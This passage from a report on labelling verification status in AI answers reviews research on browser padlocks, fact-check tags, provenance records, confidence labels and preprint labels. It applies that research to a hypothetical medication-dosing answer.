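Of the four terms, "encrypted" describes most exactly what the lock guarantees. With that label, people worried somewhat more about both malware, which encryption does not prevent, and someone stealing what they type, which it makes harder. If the label had helped them understand the lock, they would have worried more about malware but less about theft. "Safe", the broadest promise, had much the same effect as "encrypted". The wording therefore changed how suspicious people were in general, and there is no sign that the exact term improved their understanding. The groups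 were small, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The researchers preferred words that made people feel safest about an encrypted site, and chose "secure" over "https" because it is less technical. That was reasonable if the main danger was people avoiding good sites, but it also attached a general word to a narrow check. Chrome adopted the label in 2016, and Google announced its removal two years later.

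A longer explanation can also fail. After people had judged the plant shop, von Zezschwitz and colleagues showed them the panel behind the icon, with its message that the connection was secure. Among people who had noticed that the padlock was missing, the share who would probably order rose from 17% to 78% in the group that had seen no icon, and from 21% to 78% in the group that had seen a neutral one. The researchers see this as useful reassurance, and the shop was in fact legitimate. But the message didn't cover whether the shop would deliver any plants, and a fraudulent shop with HTTPS would have the same message.

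An exact name can also be hard to understand. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the personal finance site Mint, whose badge showed the legal name of its owner, "Intuit Inc." The name was correct, but a customer who knew only Mint could have taken it for a sign of fraud.

For the starting dose of labetalol, "matches the drug reference" is a better label than "verified" because it names a comparison that a patient can understand and repeat. The evidence from browsers suggests this will not be enough. The display should probably also state the limit that matters most for the decision, such as "not checked against your other conditions or medicines". This takes up space, particularly if an answer has ten claims, and some readers will doubt correct claims more. A company should test the wording by asking readers what the checker did *not* look at, since asking how safe they feel would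 favour the vaguest word.

### Removing the mark once passing is normal

Google eventually removed the labels that marked a connection as secure in Chrome. In *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, Emily Schechter (2018) wrote that users should expect the web to be safe by default, and announced that Chrome would drop the word "Secure" that September. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the lock with the "tune" icon, a pair of sliders that people associate with settings. Google explained that misunderstanding the lock was "not harmless", because nearly all phishing sites displayed it too (quoted in Search Engine Journal).

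The change could have lost honest sites some customers. In the plant shop survey, 74% of people would probably have ordered with the padlock showing, 53% with the tune icon and 50% with no icon. Real losses were probably much smaller than these differences, since people reacted little to missing marks in the Harvard study and the Chrome experiment. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues doubt that their percentages apply to everyday browsing.

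Removing a mark can also leave users without a way to reach the details behind it. When people were asked where they would click to learn more about the shop's security, 50% chose the padlock and 40% the tune icon, but only 16% clicked on the empty space. Google therefore kept a clickable icon on computers and Android phones, and planned to remove the lock entirely only on iPhones, where it was not clickable, according to TechSpot. An AI interface could similarly keep a plain "sources and checks" link after it stops displaying ticks.

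The main obstacle for AI answers is that passing is not yet normal, so readers can't assume that a whole answer has passed. In Google's AI summaries, the cited pages supported 89% of claims. If errors were spread independently, 69% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. That figure would be 40% if 95% of claims were supported, and about 10% if 99% were. Browsers also test every connection, whereas an AI system may never check some of its claims. If it left claims 1 to 6 about labetalol unmarked, they would look the same as claims 9 and 10, which nobody has checked.

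### Marking only failures

Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* set the goal of marking only sites that are not secure, which meant removing the positive mark from secure sites and adding a warning to the others. Google introduced the "not secure" warning in stages, first on unencrypted pages that collected passwords or card details, then on pages where people entered any data and in private browsing, and finally on all unencrypted pages. By then, 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37. If Chrome had marked every unencrypted page earlier, the warning would have appeared so often that people might have learned to ignore it.

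This order is worth copying. An AI company could first mark contradicted claims about doses, payments or legal deadlines, where a mistake can do serious harm, then mark more kinds of claims as its checker improves. In the labetalol answer, a single mark on the maintenance dose would show readers which claim could hurt someone.

If a company marks only failures, false claims that its checker misses will carry no mark, and readers may take the lack of a mark as approval. The hypothetical checker from the previous section would leave 20% of false claims unmarked. A browser can reliably tell whether a connection uses encryption, but a program that judges claims is less reliable. Claims with no evidence, failed checks and claims still waiting would also need their own marks, so the display would soon be more complicated than Chrome's.

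At today's pass rates, an AI answer about medicine should mark the claims that failed and, for each claim that passed, name the check it passed. For film release dates or recipes, where a wrong claim does little harm, marking only the failures may be worth the risk.

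## Deciding what the absence of a mark will mean

When a display marks only failures, an unmarked claim may have passed its check or never been checked. Readers have to guess which, and their guess affects how much they believe every unmarked claim.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied this guess with news headlines. In December 2016, Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Writing a false story is much easier than checking one, so most false stories were unlikely to get a tag. The researchers worked out what a rational reader should conclude from a missing tag, then ran two experiments to see what people actually conclude.

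### When a missing mark is evidence

Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are true, and that a checker puts warnings on half of the 40 false ones. Of the 80 unmarked claims, 60 are true. A reader who knows all this should raise their belief in an unmarked claim from 60% to 75%, even if nobody has checked that claim. This applies to the 20 false claims the checker missed as well as to the true ones.

Suppose the checker also marks half of the true claims as true. Then 30 true and 20 false claims remain unmarked, so an unmarked claim again has a 60% chance of being true, and the missing mark carries no information.

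In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, t the share of true claims that carry any mark, and f the share of false claims that do:

P(true | no mark) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Belief in unmarked claims should rise when false claims are marked more often than true ones, and fall when true claims are marked more often.

The model in *The Implied Truth Effect* also allows for mistakes by fact-checkers. In this model, a warning lowers belief in the headline that carries it and raises belief in headlines without one, whatever readers believe about the error rate and how many headlines were checked. Adding "true" marks eliminates the increase for unmarked headlines.

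A missing mark is no evidence either way only if true and false claims are equally likely to get a mark, and with automated checkers they may not be. A true statement about a drug usually appears in some reference work that a search can find. A statement the model made up may match nothing, so the checker returns "no evidence found" instead of "contradicted". If 60 of 100 claims are true, and 70% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones get a mark, then 18 true and 24 false claims are left unmarked. An unmarked claim is then true only about 43% of the time, so "unverified" is evidence against a claim even though the checker found nothing wrong with it.

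The bias can also go the other way. If a company checks its riskiest claims first, it will mark false claims more often, and the unmarked ones will be safer than average. To find out which case applies, a designer would need experts to judge a sample of the unmarked claims.

### What readers concluded

In the first experiment, in July and August 2017, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated. A control group saw no warnings, while everyone else saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the control group. In the group that saw warnings, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines also rated slightly higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530 in the control group. In the researchers' regression, a warning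 lowered ratings by 0.032 and a missing warning raised them by 0.011, about a third as much.

The effects are small, and the rise is far smaller than Bayes' rule would justify. If readers had known that half of the false headlines carried warnings, their estimate that an untagged headline was true should have risen from 22% to 36%. Many people may not have noticed the tag or understood it. When the researchers asked some of the warning group about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that someone had checked and verified them.

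The second experiment, in February 2019, used much more noticeable marks. The 1,568 participants, who all said they were willing to share political content on social media, saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw no marks. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamped across the picture on twelve of the false headlines. A third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" stamps on twelve of the true headlines. The researchers told everyone that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and explained to each group what a stamp or a missing stamp meant.

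| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headline without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headline with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headline without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

A "FALSE" stamp cut sharing of a false headline by almost half. Leaving a false headline unstamped beside stamped ones raised sharing from 29.8% to 36.2%, but this increase disappeared when the researchers added "TRUE" stamps. Across true and false headlines together, a missing stamp affected sharing about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did.

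People's explanations fit this pattern. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. In the group that saw both stamps, 16.0% thought so, even though this group had been told in the instructions that unstamped headlines were unchecked. Some readers will probably misunderstand the rule even when a designer explains it clearly.

When the only stamp was "FALSE", it was reasonable for readers to trust unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 headlines were true, compared with half of the whole set. The reaction in the group with both stamps is harder to justify. Half of its unstamped headlines were true, the same as in the whole set, so the missing stamp should have made no difference. Yet this group shared unstamped headlines less than the control group did, and the drop was larger for the true ones. Pennycook and colleagues infer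 that people consider more than accuracy when they decide what to share. For example, they might worry about looking careless if they share an unchecked story when checked ones are available.

The published rates, averaged over stamped and unstamped headlines, imply that people in the control group were 11 percentage points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The gap was 23 points when only false headlines were stamped and 26 when true headlines were stamped too. Both schemes therefore helped overall, but the checkers had caught three-quarters of the false headlines.

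### How many errors the warnings must catch

Warnings reduce belief in the false claims they mark and raise belief in the false claims they miss. For the total effect on false claims to be good, the share caught must be larger than:

rise for a missed claim / (rise for a missed claim + fall for a marked claim)

The regression figures from the first experiment give a threshold of 0.0112 / (0.0112 + 0.0324), or about 26%. The sharing rates from the second give 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7), or about 32%. The paper puts it at about a third. The threshold applies to the share of claims caught by the time someone reads them. The paper cites a leaked 2017 Facebook email, according to which the "Disputed" tag took more than three days to appear after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, even a story that later got a tag could benefit from not having one.

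The calculation assumes that the rise stays the same however few claims the checker catches, which is probably too pessimistic. Pennycook and colleagues note that the effect may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked, and this follows from the model. If a checker catches only 10% of false claims and readers know it, their belief in an unmarked claim should rise from 60% to just 62.5%. Their average belief in false claims, whether caught or missed, would fall to about 56%.

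In this simple model, warnings that readers trust do net harm only if readers overestimate how many false claims the checker catches. Suppose they think it catches half, so they give unmarked claims a 75% chance of being true. If it really catches 10%, their average belief in false claims rises to 67.5%, which is worse than having no warnings. An AI company with a weak checker should therefore avoid implying that it has checked everything, as a polished display with one red mark in a long answer could easily do.

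Research on warnings rarely tests this situation. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pools 21 experiments that put warnings on a high proportion of the false posts.

The threshold also gives every false claim equal weight. A checker that catches nine wrong film dates and misses one wrong drug dose has caught 90% of the errors, but the dose may matter more than all the dates together. True claims also gain credibility when they go unmarked, and the threshold doesn't count that benefit.

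### Whether other studies find the effect

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found that tagging some false headlines had no significant effect on ratings of untagged ones. In the experiment, run in May 2017 with 2,994 Americans, some groups saw "Disputed" or "Rated false" tags on four of six false headlines. Ratings of the other two rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale beside "Disputed" tags and by 0.04 beside "Rated false" tags. On the same scale, the rise in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues comes to about 0.03. The margins of error in the 2017 experiment were around 0.1, so its result is as consistent with an effect of that size as with no effect.

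*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) also found no significant change in ratings of false posts that were left uncorrected. In March 2021, the study showed Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Two of the three groups saw user comments debunking four of the six false posts. Ratings of the uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 on a four-point scale when the comments had no link and fell by 0.06 when they linked to a fact check. But the comments had little effect even on the posts they corrected, so there was little effect to spread to the others. One user's objection to a post also gives readers no reason to think that anybody has checked the rest.

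Labels for AI-generated material raise a similar question, since labelling only some AI images may make unlabelled images look authentic. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) reports an April 2025 experiment in which 877 German Instagram users saw twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. For two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

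Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, or 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the direct effect. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of unlabelled image separately, belief rose by 0.024 for authentic photographs and 0.011 for AI images, and only the rise for photographs was significant. The study was too small to confirm this difference, but if it is real, it is good news, because people would mostly be gaining trust in authentic photographs.

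*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested "AI-Generated" labels with 1,354 people in the US and the EU, using news posts that combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images. The groups that saw labels were slightly better at spotting false claims beside AI images, correctly judging 84.9% of them false, compared with 82.1% without labels. But they also believed more of the false claims beside human-made photographs and fewer of the true claims beside AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

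In this experiment, true and false claims were equally common beside both kinds of picture. A missing label was therefore no evidence of whether a claim was true, and readers who relied on it were mistaken. They may have assumed that the platform labels everything that is false. The researchers also suggest that the labels may have drawn attention to AI images and away from older tricks, such as using a real photograph out of context.

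*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found no significant change in ratings of unlabelled headlines when other headlines were labelled "AI-generated" or "False". This was an exploratory test on data from 2023. The AI label lowered ratings of labelled headlines by only 2.66 percentage points, so an effect a third as large on unlabelled headlines would have been under one point and hard to detect. In the group that saw "False" labels, every false headline had one, so there were no unlabelled false headlines whose ratings could rise.

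Field data mostly cover marked posts. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* reports that, in an analysis of more than 431 million reposts on X, a community note cut the later spread of a misleading post by 61.2% on average. The figure does not show what happened to misleading posts without notes. Some other studies compare posts that have notes with posts that have no visible note. If notes elsewhere make the unmarked posts more credible, these studies overstate how much notes help.

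Together, the experiments suggest that a missing mark raises belief slightly when marks are subtle, and more when marks are prominent and readers know they are based on a systematic check. This fits the browser studies, in which people hardly reacted when a familiar badge disappeared. Nothing on those pages drew attention to the missing badge, whereas a warning on one headline makes readers think about checking when they look at the next.

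None of these experiments tested unmarked claims inside a single AI answer. The effect could well be larger there, because a reader who sees a red mark on one dose can reasonably assume the checker read the rest of the paragraph.

### Three policies for ten claims

A company could mark only failures, mark passes and failures, or mark every claim, including those it has not checked. The hypothetical checker from earlier, which passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, shows the difference. Suppose 80% of claims are true. The checker reviews 80% of all claims, chosen regardless of whether they are true, and fails every checked claim it does not pass.

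| Policy | Claims marked "supported" | Claims with no mark | Claims marked "not checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | – | 91% true | – |
| Passes and failures | 95% true | 80% true | – |
| Everything | 95% true | – | 80% true |

If the company marks only failures, a reader who gives each unmarked claim a 91% chance of being true is right on average. But unmarked claims include both those that passed, of which 95% are true, and those that weren't checked, of which only 80% are true. The reader can't tell which are which.

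The labetalol answer has six supported claims, then one partly supported, one contradicted and two unchecked.

| Policy | Marked | Unmarked | Likely misreading | If the checker breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 8 | 1–7, 9, 10 | The painkiller claim has passed | The answer looks as if it passed |
| Passes and failures | 1–6, 8 | 7, 9, 10 | The painkiller claim is probably false, or has passed | The answer looks unchecked |
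| Everything | 1–10 | None | "Not checked" means doubtful | Every claim says "not checked" |

Marking only failures gives the cleanest page, but it is the worst choice for this patient because the painkiller claim looks just like the six that passed. The policy also fails when the checker stops working, because no warnings appear and a completely unchecked answer looks like one that passed every check.

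Marking claims that pass, as well as those that fail, is safer in an outage because the ticks disappear and the answer looks unchecked. Judging by the second headline experiment, it also removes most of the implied truth effect. But readers still can't tell a partly supported claim from the two that nobody has checked, because all three are unmarked. Some readers would also misread a missing mark, as 16% of people in that experiment did even after an explanation. The same ambiguity arises when only some sentences in an answer have citations.

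A company that marks answers as having passed a check commits to keeping those marks reliable. A model update can change the kind of text that checkers review, and *Verified, not generated* recommends recording who checked what, and when. Less evidence exists about confirming true statements than about correcting false ones. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether such confirmation still affects beliefs weeks later.

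If the company marks every claim, readers don't have to guess what a missing mark means. But a short answer would then have ten marks, and readers would probably doubt some unchecked claims that are true. In the second headline experiment, sharing of true headlines without a stamp fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other true headlines had "TRUE" stamps, and an explicit "not checked" label might lower it further. The tradeoff is reasonable for the painkiller claim, because the patient should ask a pharmacist anyway.

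A single general caution at the top of the answer is a poor substitute, though it would take less space. Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles. It lowered ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points and of untagged false headlines by 0.08, so it made people doubt both kinds and did not help them tell the two apart.

A company could also leave the six supported claims unmarked and mark the other four. This needs fewer marks, and "no mark" would have only one intended meaning, "passed". But if the program had an outage or missed a claim, the unchecked claims would again appear to have passed. It is safer to let "no mark" mean "not checked", or to mark every claim.

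For medical, legal and financial answers, it is better to mark everything. The program may still miss a claim when it splits up the answer, so the interface should treat all text as "not checked" from the start and change a passage's status only when its result arrives. Any claim the program missed will then correctly remain "not checked".

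## Choosing words and symbols for content that is not fully verified

If every claim in the labetalol answer has a mark, the designer needs words for the claims that were not fully verified. Claim 7 is partly supported, and nobody has checked claims 9 and 10. A good label would tell the patient how far the check got without making her think the claim is false. Experiments with similar words show that readers often mistake such a label for a verdict on the content, or miss its meaning entirely.

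### "Incomplete" and "invalid"

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, found that people treated a gap in a picture's history as a flaw in the picture. The researchers built an imitation Twitter feed and asked 595 people in the US and UK to rate nine posts with images or videos. Everyone then rated the same posts again, now with an icon on each that opened its provenance record. The records followed the C2PA standard and could be in one of three states:

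- **Normal:** nothing is wrong with the record.
- **Incomplete:** the record has a gap, for example because someone edited the picture with software that does not update such records.
- **Invalid:** someone tampered with the record.

Nobody explained these words to the participants. About half of them saw only normal records, and the rest saw a mixture. The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale changed for honest posts, whose pictures matched their claims.

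| Record | Change in trust | Change in perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with only normal records | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Normal, in a mixed feed | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 |

The published figures imply that the perceived accuracy of honest posts with an invalid record fell from about 3.8 to about 2.6, so the average reader went from believing true content to doubting it.

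The finding that "incomplete" lowered trust rests on a single news article, which was true. It holds up in a comparison between groups, where trust in the article changed 0.48 points less favourably among people who saw an incomplete record than among those who saw a normal one. The researchers also put "incomplete" on a doctored picture, where the word made no detectable difference. Trust in that picture fell with either record, probably because both showed that someone had combined several images.

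Believing an honest post less is an error, even if the reader's caution seems sensible. By Bayes' rule, the label "incomplete" should reduce belief only if gaps are more common in the records of dishonest posts. Feng and colleagues expected no change, because a gap is not evidence about whether the claim is accurate. As long as few programs write these records, many honest pictures will have gaps in theirs. Tampering is more suspicious, so some loss of trust in a post with an invalid record is reasonable, but in this case it still made people's judgments less accurate. Feng and colleagues also warn that someone could damage a record on purpose to discredit a true picture.

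The same error could hurt a patient. If the label "incomplete" beside claim 7 makes her doubt the whole claim, she will also doubt the maximum daily dose, which the source confirms, and might take too much.

The same posts with the same normal records also gained slightly more trust (0.08 points) and perceived accuracy (0.09 points) when other posts in the feed had incomplete or invalid records. This resembles the implied truth effect, except that the posts that benefited here were also marked.

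Feng and colleagues tested three designs for the icon and four names for the record, such as "content credentials" and "content history". Neither the icon nor the name detectably affected trust, perceived accuracy or how well people thought they understood the display. But the researchers did not test alternatives to the words "incomplete" and "invalid", so the choice of word for an intermediate state could still matter.

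Participants rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but their comments suggest that they overestimated it. One person could not tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check itself had gone wrong. Another wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something "more condemning", such as "unreliable source". Several asked for traffic-light colours, and one liked the colour change because it showed there could be "a problem with the image", when it actually signalled a problem with the record. The researchers therefore suggest that early versions of such displays could omit colour.

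### "High confidence" and "low confidence"

Warren and colleagues found in interviews that people disagree about what a confidence label means, and several interviewees switched between meanings during the same conversation.

How people interpret a confidence percentage affects what they check. Someone who takes "85% confident" as an 85% chance of being right will still look up a drug dose. Someone who takes it to mean that 85% of the answer matches a source may look for the other 15%. Someone who thinks the system has verified the answer has no reason to check anything. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, though a few objected that a percentage is vague if nobody explains how the system calculated it.

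In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Knowing when a chatbot was unsure was rated as important by 79% for health advice, 77% for legal advice and 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources provided. About 81% had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, and only 10% thought chatbots helped them very much in judging whether to trust a response.

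Their June 2025 experiment compared several ways of showing confidence:

- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" or a warning that not all sources agreed

Other groups saw source icons alone or no indicator. The gap in accuracy ratings between high and low confidence was only about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it did not differ detectably between the four formats. Even with a low-confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.62 out of 5, so people tended to think the answer was more accurate than not. If they had read "30%" as the chance that the answer was right, they should have thought it was probably wrong.

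The researchers next told everyone whether the answer was correct and asked them again about trust and overall impressions, but not accuracy. Ratings no longer differed by type of indicator, while correctness had a very large effect. We can learn little from this about whether the labels are useful, because people who have been told whether an answer is correct no longer need to estimate it, and a patient reading about labetalol at home has not been told.

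The second round of questions did show that overstating confidence can reduce trust. After people learned whether the answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. It fell most when a high-confidence answer was wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. Such indicators would protect the system's reputation, but if correct answers are often labelled "low confidence", the label will become less informative and some readers will reject good advice.

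The paper also suggests that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions, where people say they need them most. The accuracy ratings do not clearly support this, since the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics. A safer conclusion is that the effect was small for all three topics. People saw one screenshot and had no decision to make, so the labels might have a larger or smaller effect on someone about to take a drug.

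"Low confidence" is therefore a poor label for claims 9 and 10. It describes the model's estimate, but the patient needs to know that nobody has checked the claims against a source.

### "Disputed" and "rated false"

Fact-checkers have faced a similar choice between cautious and direct wording. In a 2017 experiment, Clayton and colleagues tested two tags that differed only in the verdict, "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Without a tag, 29% of people thought a false headline was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% with the "Disputed" tag and 16% with the "Rated false" tag. The difference between the two tags was statistically significant on the full four-point scale. Neither tag measurably reduced how willing people said they were to share the headlines.

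Direct wording is better when a check has contradicted a claim. "Disputed" can suggest that reasonable people still disagree, which is misleading when the answer gives a maintenance dose five times too high.

More important for intermediate states, "disputed" reduced belief about three-quarters as much as "rated false", so readers evidently did not treat it as neutral. Every tagged headline was false, so this reduction was helpful, but the experiment could not show how the word affects belief in a true claim. An AI company should keep "disputed" for claims on which sources conflict, such as the film that one page dated to 2023 and another to 2024. Even then, "sources give 2023 and 2024" is more useful.

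Clear warnings also work on people who distrust the organisation behind them. Martel and Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 people. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by the fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that warning labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that belief fell by about 20% among the quarter of people who trusted fact-checkers least, and by 12.9% among those who did not trust them at all.

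These figures concern posts that fact-checkers had found to be false, so they support a plain warning on claim 8. They don't show how a distrustful reader would respond to the label "not checked". A program's warning may also have less effect than a fact-checker's. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes mixed evidence on naming the source of a warning, but cites a 2020 study in which labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. Attitudes to AI may well have changed since then.

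Some labels avoid giving a verdict. In 2020, Twitter put the line "Get the facts about mail-in ballots" under posts by Donald Trump. A reader who did not click it could not tell whether the post was false, misleading or just about a popular subject.

*Misinformation Warning Labels* (Sharevski, Jachim and colleagues, 2021) tested Twitter's tags and full covers on posts about COVID-19 vaccines, with 319 American users in January and February 2021. A tag under a misleading post did not significantly lower the post's perceived accuracy. A cover shown before the post lowered it from "somewhat accurate" to "not very accurate" on average. The cover was also harder to overlook, so the wording may not explain the difference. With only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect of the tag.

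More information may help where a short tag fails. *Fact checks, not false tags, counter COVID-19 misinformation* (2022) reports that Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found journalistic fact checks countered false claims about COVID-19 better than the "false" tags common on social media. This finding supports showing the correct dose for claim 8, 200–400 mg twice daily, beside the warning.

### "Preprint" and the value of an explanation

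A preprint is a scientific paper that its authors have made public before peer review, in which other experts examine the paper for a journal. Like claims 9 and 10, a preprint may be entirely correct but has not had the usual check.

*Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) tested whether the public finds research less credible when it is called a "preprint". In one study, 204 people in Germany read about five findings from psychology and behavioural science. Some were told that the findings came from preprints, others that they came from peer-reviewed articles. Credibility ratings averaged 4.09 out of 7 for the preprints and 4.24 for the peer-reviewed articles, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A larger American study gave the same result.

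When the researchers then added an explanation of preprints and peer review, people rated preprints as less credible than reviewed articles, by 0.7 standard deviations in one of these studies. A shorter explanation also worked. Real preprints rarely include such an explanation. Of 200 that the researchers examined in 2020, 15.5% mentioned that they had not yet been peer-reviewed, and none explained that peer review is a form of quality control.

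The word "preprint" fails as a label on its own because many readers don't know what it means. For *Public understanding of preprints* (2024), Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues collected 1,702 definitions of the word from American students and members of the public in 2021. Only about 19% of the definitions mentioned something accurate, such as the lack of peer review, and only about 10% of those from the general public did. One person thought it meant "easier for the reader to understand". According to the science blog Absolutely Maybe, others thought it meant that the information was "complete and credible".

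Some participants had just read a news story that explained the term, which improved the students' definitions but not the general public's. Fleerackers and colleagues also point out that, in the experiments by Wingen and colleagues, a brief statement about the lack of peer review lowered credibility only when people also read what peer review involves.

An explanation has to cover what the missing check would have done. "Not checked" is easier to understand than "not peer reviewed", but a patient may still wonder whether a doctor, a program or the chatbot would have done the checking. "Not compared with a drug reference" identifies the missing check. *Preprints in times of COVID19* (2021) proposes replacing "preprint" with plainer names such as "Manuscript awaiting peer review". The suggestion is sensible, but it is based on judgement, not a test.

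A label that lowers credibility does not necessarily improve readers' judgment. Several of these studies used findings that *Nature* and *Science* had actually published, so people who trusted the findings less because of the preprint label were doubting peer-reviewed work. Some extra doubt was reasonable given what the researchers had told them, but how much depends on how often unreviewed findings turn out to be wrong, which the experiments did not measure.

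### Uncertainty in words or numbers

Official statistics offer another way to express incomplete knowledge. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some people read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

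Across the four experiments, adding a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence reduced it by 0.55. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, but the range had no clear effect on that. The range probably reduced trust less because it showed readers how far off the figure could be. Readers of the sentence had no way to know that the unemployment figure was uncertain by only about 5% in either direction.

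In the second experiment, the researchers varied the amount of uncertainty by halving or doubling the range and by changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", but people did not perceive significantly more or less uncertainty. If AI users reacted the same way, they would hardly use the distinctions between "mostly supported", "partly supported" and "weakly supported".

Very mild hedges, such as "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000", did not make figures seem less certain to readers than the numbers alone. A chatbot that writes "usually" or "around" before a doubtful dose probably won't alert users to the doubt.

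Ranges also worked reasonably well outside the laboratory. In October 2019, the researchers varied a live BBC News article about unemployment and surveyed 1,531 of its readers. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" recognised more uncertainty than those who saw only "3.9%", but did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less.

Other research found some negative reactions to ranges. The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies in which 25–49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A 2023 follow-up to the experiments, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, cites a study in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered general trust in scientists.

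A range suits a measured number, but it can't show whether labetalol is safe with a painkiller, because that claim is not a measurement and nobody has checked it. The company could instead publish how often such claims are right. If experts had reviewed a sample of unchecked claims and found 80% correct, the label could read "8 in 10 unchecked claims like this were correct when experts reviewed them". This would avoid the ambiguity of "80% confident", but the figure might reassure a patient who should ask a pharmacist.

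### Wording for the labetalol answer

The following labels describe what the checker did. The last two apply if the pending checks on claims 9 and 10 end without a verdict.

| Claim and state | Candidate wording | Words to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 7, partly supported | "The drug reference confirms the 2,400 mg maximum. It does not say how to split the dose." | "Incomplete", "disputed" |
| 9 and 10, not yet checked | "Not checked yet. We have not compared this with a drug reference. Ask a pharmacist before relying on it." | "Low confidence", "unverified" |
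| 9, check failed | "We could not complete the check. Ask a pharmacist." | "Invalid" |
| 10, no evidence found | "We searched one drug reference and found nothing about missed doses. Ask a pharmacist." | "Unverified", "false" |

Experiments support avoiding the words "incomplete", "invalid" and "disputed", though they used pictures and headlines instead of AI answers. There is good evidence that users interpret "confidence" in several ways. The preprint studies support explaining the missing check, and the fact-check studies support a direct warning on the contradicted dose.

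The objection that "unverified" covers several different states rests mostly on judgement, because none of these experiments tested the word on an AI answer.

The exact sentences in the table are also untested. Until someone compares the label for unchecked claims with and without "this may be right or wrong", leaving the phrase out is more cautious. It might stop readers from taking "not checked" as "false", but it resembles "could be somewhat higher or lower", which reduced trust more than a range did. The advice to ask a pharmacist is based on what the patient should do in each state, not on evidence that people will follow it.

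The choice of symbol is also a judgement, because the one direct comparison of icons found no difference. A plain grey outline seems reasonable for every intermediate state, with a text label to identify the state. Amber would look like a mild warning, and a half-filled tick could make a claim look half true. Red should be kept for claims that a source contradicts.

Before choosing a label, the company can show it to people who have not seen any instructions and ask them what the checker has found so far. For claim 9, the correct answer is "nothing". If many people say the claim is probably wrong, the label needs different words.

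## Marking the whole answer, single claims or single words

A label such as "contradicted" can cover the whole labetalol answer, the claim about the maintenance dose, or just the figure "1,000–2,000 mg". When each label covers more text, the patient has fewer labels to read but can't locate the problem as precisely.

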